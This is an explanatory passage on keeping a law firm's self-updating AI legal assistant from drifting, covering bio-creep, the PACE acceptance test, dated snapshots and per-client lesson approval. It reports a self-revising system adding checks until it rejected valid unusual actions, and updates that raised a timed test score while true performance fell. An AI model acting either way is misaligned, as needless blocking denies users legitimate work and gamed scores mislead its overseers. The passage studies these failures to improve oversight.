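A firm can reject every change that does serious harm and still end up with a much worse system. For example, it might accept a change if the success rate falls by no more than half a percentage point, since its tests can't reliably detect a smaller decline. After ten such changes, the success rate could have fallen from 90% to 85%, raising the error rate from 10% to 15%. Each version would have passed because the firm compared it only with the previous one.

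Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep regularly occurred under approval policies that didn't control the error rate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the errors of successive tests can accumulate. Methods that control these errors may fail when the kinds of cases change over time.

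A system that accepts only changes that raise its test score can still accept useless ones, because some scores rise by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on very small models that repeatedly revised their own instructions. Each revision was scored on the same 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, the models still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 fresh questions, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

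PACE requires stronger evidence. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the questions that exactly one version gets right. The new version starts with a score of 1, which the program multiplies by 1.5 when the new version is right and by 0.5 when the old one is. The firm accepts the change if the score reaches 20, for example after eight wins in a row. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. In the experiment, PACE stopped almost all the false changes. But the 5% applies to each proposal, so a firm that tested 40 useless changes could still expect to accept up to two.

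A test may also miss the harm. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of updates can keep raising the score on a timed test while true performance falls. In its example, each update replaces slow, correct work with fast, correct work on fewer tasks. A test with a longer time limit exposes the loss. Likewise, a firm that tests every change on short agreements should regularly run a fuller test that includes long ones.

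Sensible repairs can also interfere with one another. Yu, Yuan and colleagues let a system revise its own procedure for difficult customer-service tasks. The system kept adding checks, each of which could prevent a real failure, until the procedure rejected valid but slightly unusual actions. With the final version, the system completed only 41.8% of simple tasks. When it had to preserve key features of the original procedure, it completed 52.8% and also did better on the difficult tasks.

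The firm can limit this drift by comparing every version with the last one that passed a full approval. It might let learning continue until 10 of 1,000 test answers differ from that version's answers, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. It would then pause learning and put the whole system through the release steps again. The firm should count improvements as well as losses, because lawyers need to know how the assistant behaves now.

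### Choosing safeguards

The archive-copy rule shows how differently the main safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Effect on the archive-copy rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each proposed lesson | Stops it if the approver asks which clients it covers | The approver may skim, and may miss how lessons interact |
| Separate memory for each client | Confines it to the drug company | It may still be wrong for that company's other agreements |
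| Dated snapshots | Let the firm restore the system of 28 February | They don't prevent the error, and restoring one loses later lessons |
| Tests before a lesson takes effect | Expose it if a test agreement forbids keeping copies | They miss types of agreement that the test set lacks |
| Expiry after 90 days | None, because the firm found it after three weeks | It also deletes rules that are still right |
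| Limit on total change | Probably none, because one rule changes few answers | It reacts only after changes have accumulated |

The firm should start by keeping a separate memory for each client and having a person approve each lesson. Separate memories also reduce the risk that one client's terms appear in another client's note. If one agreement in ten produces a proposed lesson, a lawyer has 200 to review each year, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. The form for proposing a lesson should require the client, the type of agreement, any exceptions and the source. A lesson that applies to all clients belongs in the playbook and should go through the same tests as any other playbook change.

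*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work for coding agents. The program turns a user's correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions, and leaves the rule inactive if its scope is unclear. Where possible, it prepares an automatic check of whether the agent follows the rule. Before using the check, the program tests it on examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it.

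With GPT-5.6 Sol, agents violated users' preferences at a rate of 39.2% on one set of new tasks, compared with 81.5% for the best rival method. On another set, the rates were 12.6% and 15.6%. The users were simulated, so real corrections may be harder to interpret. In a separate test, agents with an ordinary memory tool still violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences. A firm therefore has to test whether the assistant follows a stored lesson where it applies and ignores it elsewhere.

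The firm already needs snapshots for its records. A rule should ideally expire when the reason for it no longer applies. For example, the drug company's exception should end when the framework agreement does. A fixed 90-day limit might delete it partway through a contract.
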